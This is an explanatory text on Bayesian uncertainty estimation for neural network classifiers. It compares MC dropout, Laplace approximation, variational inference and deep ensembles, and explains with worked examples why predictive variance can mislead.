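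Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier had only two possible settings of its weights, both equally plausible before training. One relies on body shape and the other on dark fur. If the first gives each of ten training labels a probability of 0.8 and the second gives each 0.7, their likelihoods are $0.8^{10} = 0.107$ and $0.7^{10} = 0.028$. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.79 and 0.21. For a photograph of a polar bear, the body-shape setting gives "ape" a probability of 0.05 and the dark-fur setting gives it 0.97. The posterior predictive probability of "ape" is 0.79 × 0.05 + 0.21 × 0.97 = 0.24. With 100 training images instead of ten, the body-shape setting would be about 630,000 times as probable as the other, so the prediction would be very close to 0.05 and almost no epistemic uncertainty would remain.

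A real network has millions of weights, so nobody can calculate either integral exactly. The usual approach is to draw $M$ settings $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ from the posterior, or from something that approximates it, and average their predictions:

$$p(y = k \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y = k \mid x, \theta_m).$$

Averaging the sampled networks' predictions gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the predictive probability. If four of five sampled networks give "ape" a probability of 0.05 and the fifth gives it 0.97, the estimate is about 0.23.

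The result is again a list of class probabilities that add up to 1. Its largest entry can be treated like any other confidence score, so ECE, AUROC and temperature scaling all apply. Like an ordinary softmax output, the list leaves no probability for "none of these".

Ordinary training minimises the sum of the cross-entropy, added up over the training images, and a weight-decay penalty. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux*, the cross-entropy term is the negative log-likelihood, and weight decay corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Training therefore finds the peak of the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and an ordinary network makes its predictions from this point alone.

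### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose two sampled networks classify a photograph with logit gaps of 0 and 8 in favour of "cat" over "dog". The average gap is 4, which would give a confidence of 0.98. But the networks' probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9997, which average only 0.75. This average is lower because raising the gap from 4 to 8 adds only about 0.02 to the probability, while lowering it to 0 subtracts about 0.48.

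When the logit gap follows a bell curve across the posterior, a simple formula approximates the average. David MacKay used it for neural networks in 1992, and Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) set it out in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the gap and $s$ its standard deviation. With only two classes, the softmax reduces to the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and

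$$p(\text{cat} \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \sigma\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

The derivation replaces the logistic function with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, scaled so that both have a slope of 1/4 at zero. The average of this curve over a normal distribution has an exact formula. Replacing the cumulative curve in that formula with the logistic function gives the result above.

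With a mean gap of 4, confidence falls steadily as the sampled networks disagree more:

| Standard deviation $s$ | Divisor | Adjusted gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.49 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 1.48 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 5.11 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The divisor works like a temperature that varies from image to image. Ordinary temperature scaling would divide the gap by the same number for a typical cat and for a photograph that the sampled networks disagree about. Bayesian averaging can leave the cat's gap nearly unchanged and shrink the photograph's a lot, so it can change how images rank by confidence even with two classes, where temperature scaling cannot. A mean gap of 0 still gives a probability of exactly 0.5, so under this approximation the predicted class stays the same as long as the mean gap equals the trained network's gap.

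### Confidence far from the training data

The same formula explains what Bayesian averaging does about the extreme overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Suppose an engineer gives only the last layer's weights a probability distribution, a Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For an image with features $\phi$, the variance of the logit gap is

$$s^2 = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi.$$

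Doubling the features doubles both the mean gap $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$. Far from the data, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible, and the adjusted gap approaches $\mu / (s\sqrt{\pi/8})$. This ratio stays constant because $\mu$ and $s$ grow at the same rate.

The next table uses the earlier example, in which the input is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the gap is $\alpha/2$, with the standard deviation also assumed to be $\alpha/2$. The last column shows the effect of a later repair, explained below.

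| Factor $\alpha$ | Ordinary network | Bayesian average | Bayesian average with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence has a limit below 1 for two-class ReLU networks, and that a Gaussian over the last layer is enough. If $w$ is the mean of the last layer's weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the direction where those weights vary least, the limit is at most

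$$\sigma\left(\frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right).$$

This guarantee can be weak. With $\|w\| = 2$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 1$, the bound is 0.96, but with $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$ it is indistinguishable from 1. The theorem also holds for any Gaussian, even one that does not approximate a posterior, so it shows that averaging over varied weights limits confidence, but not that the resulting confidence is appropriate.

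One experiment tested a ResNet-18 that distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes on noise images whose pixel values had been multiplied by 100. The ordinary network's confidence on these images averaged 98.9%. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 97.6%, whereas a Bayesian last layer reduced it to 50.6%. The Bayesian layer also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

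Results with ten classes were less consistent. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer cut a CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but left a LeNet trained on handwritten digits 99.9% confident. A Gaussian over all the LeNet's layers reduced its confidence to 55.6%. On images of house numbers, a more realistic test for the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method lowered average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9% but raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964. The noise tests gave the Bayesian methods an advantage, because the researchers had chosen the width of the prior partly to lower confidence on other noise images.

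The theorem does not guarantee that the limit is chance level. A two-class network whose confidence settles at 0.83 is still too confident about an input unlike its training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They trace the problem to the network's finite number of ReLU features, which makes the variance $s^2$ grow only with the square of $\alpha$. Adding infinitely many random ReLU features, spread outwards from the training data, makes the variance grow with the cube of $\alpha$. The standard deviation then eventually outgrows the mean, and confidence falls to chance. In the last column of the table, the added variance is $0.01\alpha^3$.

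The combined effect of an infinite number of features is a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) with a simple formula for its variance. An engineer can add this variance to a trained Bayesian network without retraining it. The process has a mean of zero everywhere and a variance close to zero near the training data, so predictions on familiar images hardly change.

The repair also covers networks with many classes. The approximation for $K$ classes divides each class's mean logit $\mu_k$ by a factor that depends on its own variance $v_k$:

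$$p_k \approx \frac{\exp\left(\mu_k / \sqrt{1 + \pi v_k/8}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(\mu_j / \sqrt{1 + \pi v_j/8}\right)}.$$

Unlike the two-class version, this can change the predicted class. For example, a logit of 3 with a variance of 16 becomes 1.11, which is lower than a logit of 2 with no variance.

A Bayesian last layer gives an unfamiliar image the same confidence as a familiar one when both have the same features, because $\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$ is then also the same. Gillis and Trappenberg note that such a layer also ignores any uncertainty about the features themselves.

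### Four ways to obtain the samples

The remaining difficulty is finding settings of the weights to average over. Most practical systems use one of four methods:

| Method | What training produces | What varies between predictions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | A mean and a spread for every weight | All weights, drawn at random | Twice as many parameters, and one pass per sample |
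| MC dropout | One network trained with dropout | Which units are switched off | One pass per sample |
| Laplace approximation | One ordinary network, then a Gaussian around it | Weights drawn from the Gaussian | Measuring the curvature of the loss, then sampling |
| Deep ensemble | Several ordinary networks | Which network makes the prediction | One training run and one pass per network |

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions over weights and looks for the member $q(\theta)$ closest to the posterior. Training maximises the evidence lower bound,

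$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right).$$

The first term rewards distributions whose sampled networks fit the labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, penalises distributions far from the prior, including ones that are too narrow. Maximising the first term minus the second is equivalent to minimising the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, which cannot be calculated directly.

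The most common family, called mean-field, gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. In each training step, for each weight, the computer draws $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and sets the weight to its mean plus its standard deviation times $\varepsilon$. The optimiser can then adjust the means and standard deviations by ordinary gradient descent.

Treating weights as independent, as the mean-field approximation does, can greatly underestimate uncertainty. Suppose the data constrain the sum of two weights quite precisely but their difference only weakly, so that each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99. The closest independent distributions have standard deviations of only 0.14. A prediction equal to the difference should have a standard deviation of 2.0, but the mean-field approximation gives it 0.2.

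Variational training used to be slow and unstable on large networks. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) report in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* that a recent optimiser called IVON brings the computation it requires close to that of ordinary training. Most of the extra computation now comes at prediction, which needs a pass through the network for each sampled set of weights. Averaging only a few samples can also be less accurate than using a single network with every weight set to its mean. With a variationally trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the single network reached 77.2% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for two samples and 76.9% for four.

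Their alternative calculates the spread in one pass. Each layer takes a mean and a variance for every input value and calculates both for its outputs. For example, if a weight has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1, and its input is exactly 3, the product has a mean of 6 and a variance of 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. The final layer produces a distribution over logits, which takes little computation to sample from. The method ignores correlations between values inside the network, so the researchers correct the variances with a few scaling factors fitted on held-out data. It took 2.9 times as long as an ordinary single pass, raised accuracy to 77.5% and reduced the ECE from 0.035 to 0.014. Temperature scaling of the mean network achieved an ECE of 0.013 with almost no extra computation, so the better argument for the method on this network is its small gains in accuracy and selective prediction.

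MC dropout requires much less change to an existing network. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in MC dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times and average the softmax outputs. The passes can run in parallel. If dropout affects only the last layer, the computer can calculate the earlier layers once and reuse the results.

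The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and measures how sharply the loss rises around it. Daxberger and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Train the network as usual to find the weights $\hat\theta$ at a peak of the posterior.
2. Compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat\theta$, and invert it to obtain a covariance matrix.
3. Make predictions by averaging over a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and that covariance.

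For a single weight, if the second derivative of the loss is 4, the Gaussian has a variance of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the loss is nearly flat, with a second derivative of 0.01, the standard deviation is 10. The loss is a sum over all the training images, so adding images usually increases its second derivative and makes the Gaussian narrower.

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so engineers use shortcuts. They can ignore the connections between different weights, approximate each layer's part of the matrix as a product of two smaller ones (a Kronecker factorisation), or apply the method only to the last layer. Kristiadi and colleagues timed these options for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fitting took 23 seconds for the last-layer version and 78 for the Kronecker version. Predicting the test set took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7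 with the last-layer version and 151 with the Kronecker version of all layers.

A very narrow prior keeps the weights near $\hat\theta$ and reproduces the ordinary network's confidence, while a very wide one can make the network underconfident on familiar images, so engineers often tune the width on held-out data. Sampling can work badly when the Hessian is approximate. Daxberger and colleagues report that a linearised version of the network, which treats the logits as straight-line functions of the weights near $\hat\theta$, can give better predictions.

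A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, without an explicit distribution over weights. Five networks is a common choice, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that. The different starts usually lead to separate regions of low loss, whereas mean-field variational inference, MC dropout and the Laplace approximation mostly cover the area around one solution. This variety is the usual explanation for the strong results of ensembles.

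Sharing parts of the networks saves computation but can remove the variety among them. BatchEnsemble's members, for example, share most of their weights and differ only by small adjustments. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues, which found that the members computed nearly identical functions, so averaging them differed little from using a single network.

### A rotated digit

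Gal and Ghahramani (2016) introduced MC dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, where they objected that softmax outputs are "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". To illustrate the problem, they trained a LeNet on handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps to produce 12 images and ran each through the network 100 times.

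The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the first image, the logit for "1" was far above the others on every pass, so the prediction was stable. For the images classified as 5, the ranges of the logits for different digits overlapped. Small changes in the logits could change which digit ranked first, and the softmax outputs for a single digit spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Gal and Ghahramani argue that the network should ask a person to label such an image instead of answering "5".

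A single pass would have hidden this disagreement because it produces only one list of probabilities. But the experiment uses only one digit, so it doesn't measure how often a wide spread accompanies a wrong answer. The complaint about softmax outputs is correct if "confidence" means certainty about the weights. The outputs can still be informative, since they rank right answers above wrong ones well on many datasets.

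Another of their experiments shows that a Bayesian average can be just as wrong as an ordinary prediction. They trained fully connected networks on measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii, then tested them on dates well beyond the data. The ordinary network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. The average prediction from MC dropout was also implausible, but it had a wide spread around it. The spread kept growing with distance from the data in a network with ReLU activations but levelled off in one with tanh activations, so the uncertainty depended on the network's design as well as the data.

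### Is MC dropout Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani justify the method by arguing that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the divergence between a dropout distribution over weights and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model built from several layers of Gaussian processes. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) accepts this argument and describes dropout training as "proper variational inference at no extra cost".

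Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They point out that dropout can produce only a finite set of networks, each a copy of the trained network with some parts set to zero. In a regression problem with ten weights, there were $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such copies, and none matched the function that generated the data. The dropout distribution therefore gave the true function a probability of zero, whereas the Gaussian approximations they tried gave it a positive density.

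This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because a deep ensemble contains even fewer networks, and an averaged prediction can be accurate even if none of the networks is exactly right. A more serious objection is that setting weights to zero gives the dropout distribution many separate peaks even if the true posterior has one. The positions of those peaks reflect how dropout works rather than what the data leave uncertain.

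The size of the spread has a similar problem because it depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer chooses. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2 and drops it half the time. Its output is either 0 or twice its input, whether ten training examples or ten million determined that weight. A posterior would narrow with more data. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout is better understood as changing the model, by adding a prior that favours zero weights, than as approximating the original model's posterior.

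The two sides are partly answering different questions. Dropout can be a variational method for one model while giving a poor approximation to the posterior of another. Le Folgoc and colleagues tested only small problems with known solutions, so their results don't show how badly dropout performs in a large convolutional network. But their argument means that the derivation alone is no reason to trust the spread of dropout's predictions, so an engineer needs to test that spread on held-out images.

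### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Researchers introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Others later interpreted them as a rough form of Bayesian averaging over separate peaks of the posterior. An ensemble can approximate the posterior more closely if training pulls each network towards a different random draw from the prior, as Pearce and colleagues proposed in 2020.

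Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and argue that ordinary ensembles already compute an exact posterior predictive. In empirical Bayes, the data determine the prior as well as the posterior. Their argument has three steps:

1. The best prior is the one with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the average of $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ over the prior. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the best prior puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood.
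2. All those weights have the same likelihood. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies each one's prior probability by the same number, and the posterior equals the prior.
3. If every network in an ensemble has reached the maximum likelihood, an equal mixture of those networks is one such prior. Averaging their predictions then gives the exact posterior predictive for that prior.

The proof is correct, but a prior that puts all its probability on one maximum-likelihood network satisfies the same conditions. By this argument, an ordinary overconfident network would also be performing exact Bayesian averaging, so the theorem doesn't explain why five networks should give better uncertainty estimates than one.

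Its assumptions also don't fully match real training. A network that classifies every training image correctly can always increase the likelihood by enlarging its logits, so the likelihood may have no maximum unless something limits the size of the weights. Weight decay limits them but also moves the solution away from the maximum likelihood. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues say they aim to establish a formal connection, and they acknowledge that the implied prior is extremely strong. Comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples the posterior more faithfully, test more directly how closely ensembles approximate the posterior.

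### Summarising the sampled predictions

Every sampling method produces $M$ lists of class probabilities for each image, one per sample. Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability of class $k$ from sample $m$, and let $\bar p_k$ be its average over the samples. Three common measures summarise these lists.

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k.$$

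Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

It is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they contradict one another. Predictive variance measures the spread of one class's probability directly:

$$\text{Var}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(p_{m,k} - \bar p_k\right)^2.$$

For example, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this variance with MC dropout to measure epistemic uncertainty in a two-class task.

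The following table applies all three to photographs that may show a cat or a dog, using natural logarithms:

| Sampled probabilities of "cat" | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.24 |

The second and third photographs have the same averaged prediction, as did the ambiguous digit and the shoe in the previous section. Their mutual information and predictive variance differ, which suggests that the uncertainty is aleatoric for the second and epistemic for the third.

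With two classes, the variance also has an exact decomposition. If the label is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, its total variance under the averaged prediction is $\bar p(1 - \bar p)$, and

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

For the third photograph, this is 0.25 = 0.01 + 0.24, so almost all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. For the second, it is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The total can never exceed 0.25, so a predictive variance of 0.24 is close to the largest possible.

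The more the samples disagree, the more of them an engineer needs. In the first two cases, one sample would be enough. In the third, the average of 10 random samples typically differs from the true average by about $\sqrt{0.24/10} = 0.15$, and the average of 100 by about 0.05.

The choice of measure depends on the task. Labelling a photograph is of little use if the sampled networks already agree that it is ambiguous. *Bayesian Neural Networks* describes a project that classified galaxies by shape and chose images for labelling by their mutual information, so that people spent their time on galaxies for which the sampled networks' predictions differed. Predictive entropy is more suitable for deciding whether to act on a prediction, because it includes both the disagreement between networks and the ambiguity of the image.

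In the first row, all three measures are low, but they would be equally low if the photograph showed a dog, because none of them uses the true label.

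## Why can a small predicted variance be misleading?

A small predictive variance means that the sampled networks give nearly the same probability, whether or not that probability is right. Squared error shows the difference. Let $y$ be 1 if a photograph shows a cat and 0 if it shows a dog, and let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the sampled probabilities of "cat", with average $\bar p$. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - y)^2 = (\bar p - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

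The average squared error of several networks equals the squared error of their averaged prediction plus the predictive variance. The variance doesn't depend on the true label $y$, so it can be small even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose five networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 for a photograph of a dog. Their average squared error is 0.96, of which the variance accounts for 0.00004.

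The members of an ensemble can easily share an error like this, because they usually have the same architecture and training photographs. In the earlier polar bear example, if fur colour is easier to learn than body shape, every network may rely on colour and classify the polar bear as an ape. Weight settings that rely on body shape add nothing to the variance if no sampled network uses them. Sampling the posterior more thoroughly would help, unless every plausible setting gives the same wrong answer.

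The variance is also small when the sampled probabilities for an image are all close to 0.5, so someone who accepted every image with a small variance would be wrong about half the time on such ambiguous images.

### How high probabilities hide disagreement

The softmax compresses differences between logits when the probability is close to 0 or 1. With two classes, the slope of the logistic function at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. If the logit gap has a standard deviation of $s$ across the sampled networks, the standard deviation of the probability is therefore roughly

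$$\text{sd}(p) \approx p(1-p)\,s.$$

In every row of this table, the logit gap has a standard deviation of 1:

| Mean logit gap | Probability at the mean gap | Approximate standard deviation of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |

The approximation treats the logistic curve as a straight line. If the logit gaps are normally distributed, the exact values are about 0.21 in the first row and 0.005 in the last, so the same disagreement between logits still gives a value about 40 times smaller at a mean gap of 6.

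The variance also cannot exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, as the two-class decomposition in the previous section implies. This limit is 0.25 at an average probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. Variance therefore partly repeats softmax confidence, because an image with a very high average probability must have a small variance, however much the logits differ.

For example, suppose two networks give one photograph logit gaps of 4 and 12, and another photograph gaps of 0 and 1. The gaps differ eight times as much for the first photograph, but the variance of its softmax probability is 0.00008, compared with 0.013 for the second. This is partly reasonable, because both networks clearly favour "cat" for the first photograph and a user may not care by how much.

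Further training can enlarge a network's logits without improving its accuracy. If two networks have gaps of 1 and 2 between their logits for two classes, the standard deviation of their probabilities is 0.075. Multiplying both gaps by four reduces it to 0.009 without making either network more accurate. If the networks favour different classes, with gaps of −1 and 2, the same multiplication raises the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.49. Inflated logits therefore exaggerate both agreement and disagreement between networks. Mutual information is similarly limited because it cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction.

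### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Approximate inference can also remove variance that the exact posterior would have. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved this for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). These networks perform regression, so compression by the softmax cannot explain the missing variance.

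Suppose the training inputs form two clusters, at −1 and 1, and the network's output has a variance of 0.01 at each. A good method should give a larger variance in the gap, where there is no data. But with mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, the variance anywhere between −1 and 1 is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends, or 0.02. With MC dropout, it is at most the larger of the two, or 0.01, provided the inputs are never dropped. The dropout limit holds along any straight line between two inputs, while the mean-field limit holds only along certain lines, such as those through the origin, though experiments found similar behaviour along others. Both limits apply to every distribution over the weights that the respective method allows, so a better prior or optimiser cannot remove them.

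A network with two hidden units shows why independence matters. Let $\psi$ be the ReLU function and let the output be

$$f(x) = w_1\,\psi(x+1) + w_2\,\psi(x).$$

If $w_2$ always equals $-2w_1$, the output is 0 at −1, $w_1$ at 0, and 0 again at 1. When $w_1$ has a variance of 1, the predicted variance is therefore 0 at both clusters and 1 midway between them. If the two weights are independent, their contributions cannot cancel, and the variance at 1 is $4\,\text{Var}(w_1) + \text{Var}(w_2)$. For this to be below 0.01, $\text{Var}(w_1)$, which is also the variance at 0, must be below 0.0025.

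The exact posterior does not have this limitation. Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of data and compared the results with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from a Gaussian process that represents an infinitely wide network. Both of these methods gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them, while the two approximations gave about the same uncertainty in both places.

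Foong and colleagues proved that networks with two hidden layers can in principle avoid this limit, matching any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired, even under these approximations. In practice, training did not produce such solutions. In networks with up to ten hidden layers, the standard deviations between the clusters were often about ten times too small. Even when the researchers started from a solution with suitable uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

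They also measured how the missing variance affects error when predicted variance is used to choose which data to label. The task was predicting a property of a ship's propulsion system from 14 measurements. Each method started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, chosen either by highest predicted variance or at random. The table gives the typical test error after these additions, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

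| Method | Hidden layers | Error, chosen by variance | Error, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field variational | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mean-field variational | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by variance was much worse than choosing them at random. The mean-field network kept choosing examples at the edges of the data and never chose any from the clusters nearest the centre. The Gaussian process reduced its error to a third.

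These are small regression problems, and the theorems do not cover convolutional classifiers. Foong and colleagues acknowledge that in high dimensions, few inputs may lie between others. They also cite Farquhar and colleagues, who argued in 2020, based partly on image classification benchmarks, that the mean-field approximation becomes less restrictive in deeper networks. It is therefore unclear how large the problem is in a large image classifier.

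### When variance does not reflect the amount of data

The one-weight example in the previous section showed that the spread from MC dropout at a fixed rate need not shrink as training data accumulate. Foong and colleagues report that Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer made two related observations in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Duplicating the training data leaves the predictions of MC dropout unchanged, and in linear models the spread of those predictions does not shrink as the dataset grows.

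Dropout training minimises an average loss plus a weight penalty. Copying every example ten times doesn't change the average, so training gives the same weights, and the same dropout noise gives the same spread. In a Bayesian posterior, the copies would count as new observations, and the standard deviation would typically fall by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2.

This objection assumes that the dropout rate and the weight penalty stay fixed, and the usual reply is to tune them. Suppose a layer drops each unit with probability $r$ and divides the surviving values by $1-r$ to preserve their average. The standard deviation of a unit's value, as a share of its mean, is then

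$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}},$$

which is 100% for a rate of 0.5, 33% for 0.1 and 10% for 0.01. If an engineer fits the rate to the data, the spread can therefore narrow as the dataset grows. Foong and colleagues add that the variational interpretation of dropout, with a fixed prior, itself requires a smaller weight penalty for larger datasets. Tuning can correct the overall size of the spread. It cannot make a single rate reflect which weights in a layer the data have determined well and which they have not.

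Some ensembles can have a small predicted variance even when there is very little data, because their networks agree. A bootstrap ensemble trains each network on a random resample of the training set, and Osband and colleagues point out that its only source of uncertainty is the observed data. If the training set contains two scans of a rare kind and both are labeled "benign", no resample can contain a scan of that kind with another label, so the networks may all predict "benign" with near certainty. To address this, Osband and colleagues propose adding to each member of the ensemble a different random network that training never changes.

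Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, explain the role of the prior with a simpler model that has no input features. It estimates only how often an outcome occurs. A prior with strength $\alpha$ acts like $\alpha$ earlier observations of each of two outcomes. If $s$ of $N$ observations are "benign", the posterior mean and variance of its frequency are

$$\bar\nu = \frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}, \qquad \text{Var}(\nu) = \frac{\bar\nu(1-\bar\nu)}{N+2\alpha+1}.$$

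| Benign scans | Mean, $\alpha = 0$ | Variance, $\alpha = 0$ | Mean, $\alpha = 1$ | Variance, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.056 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.50 | 0.011 |

With $\alpha = 0$, a single benign scan gives a probability of 1 and a variance of 0, the same as 20 benign scans, and so appears more certain than 20 mixed scans. With $\alpha = 1$, the variance after one benign scan is about 30 times as large as after 20. The drawback of this prior is that it pulls every estimate towards 0.5, but Grefsrud and colleagues argue that this bias is harmless where data are plentiful and desirable where they are scarce.

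### Constant uncertainty far from the data

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) proves that the uncertainty of an ensemble of ReLU networks usually levels off as inputs move further from the training data. In the proof, one feature of the input grows without limit while the others stay the same. As in the earlier proof by Hein and colleagues, the input eventually stays within a single linear region of each network. If every logit depends on the growing feature in that region, the network's softmax outputs approach fixed values. The ensemble's average prediction, its entropy, the mutual information and the variance then approach fixed values as well.

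The theorem doesn't determine whether the final level is high or low. For a single network, Ulmer and Cinà proved under one further condition that confidence approaches 1. If the same condition holds for each member of a five-network ensemble with two classes, every member ends up with a probability close to 0 or 1, and the variance depends only on how the networks split:

| Networks favouring "cat" | Average probability of "cat" | Variance |
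|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

In the first row, the ensemble's prediction is completely certain at any sufficiently large distance. Even if each network picked a class at random, all five would pick the same one about 6% of the time, and networks trained on the same data are likely to agree more often. This is compatible with Kristiadi and colleagues' result for a Gaussian over the last layer, since they proved that confidence has a limit below 1 but did not prove that it keeps falling.

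Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem on an artificial two-dimensional dataset with two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons. Ordinary ensembles and MC dropout both had large regions of constant uncertainty that stretched away from the data. An ensemble that pulled each network towards a different random draw from the prior had fewer such regions, possibly because its members were more varied. The theorem is more directly relevant to data such as medical measurements, where a single value can be far outside its usual range, than to images, where pixel values have a maximum.

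Grefsrud and colleagues found a similar problem more recently when they compared six methods, including an ordinary ensemble, MC dropout and two newer neural network methods, on three artificial two-class datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the neural network methods produced uncertainty that consistently reflected the lack of data for OOD inputs. The researchers caution against generalising beyond these datasets and methods.

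### Why larger models disagree less

Variance across networks can also shrink because each network, or group of networks, is itself an average. Kirsch (2024) demonstrates this in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* by grouping an ensemble's members into smaller ensembles and measuring how much the groups disagree. If the probabilities from independently trained networks have variance $v$, the averages of groups of $M$ networks have variance $v/M$.

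Suppose 80% of networks give "cat" a probability of nearly 1 for some photograph and the rest give it nearly 0. The variance between single networks is 0.16. Between groups of 16 networks it is 0.01, and between groups of 64 it is 0.0025. The groups agree because each is a good estimate of the same average, 0.8, but the training data determine the photograph's class no better than before. The disagreement is now inside the groups. In terms of mutual information,

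$$\text{total disagreement} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{average disagreement within groups}.$$

Kirsch trained 24 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on images of house numbers fell towards zero, and its AUROC for separating these images from CIFAR-10 images fell slightly. Kirsch argues that this small loss is enough to cancel the advantage of mutual information over simpler scores such as softmax confidence.

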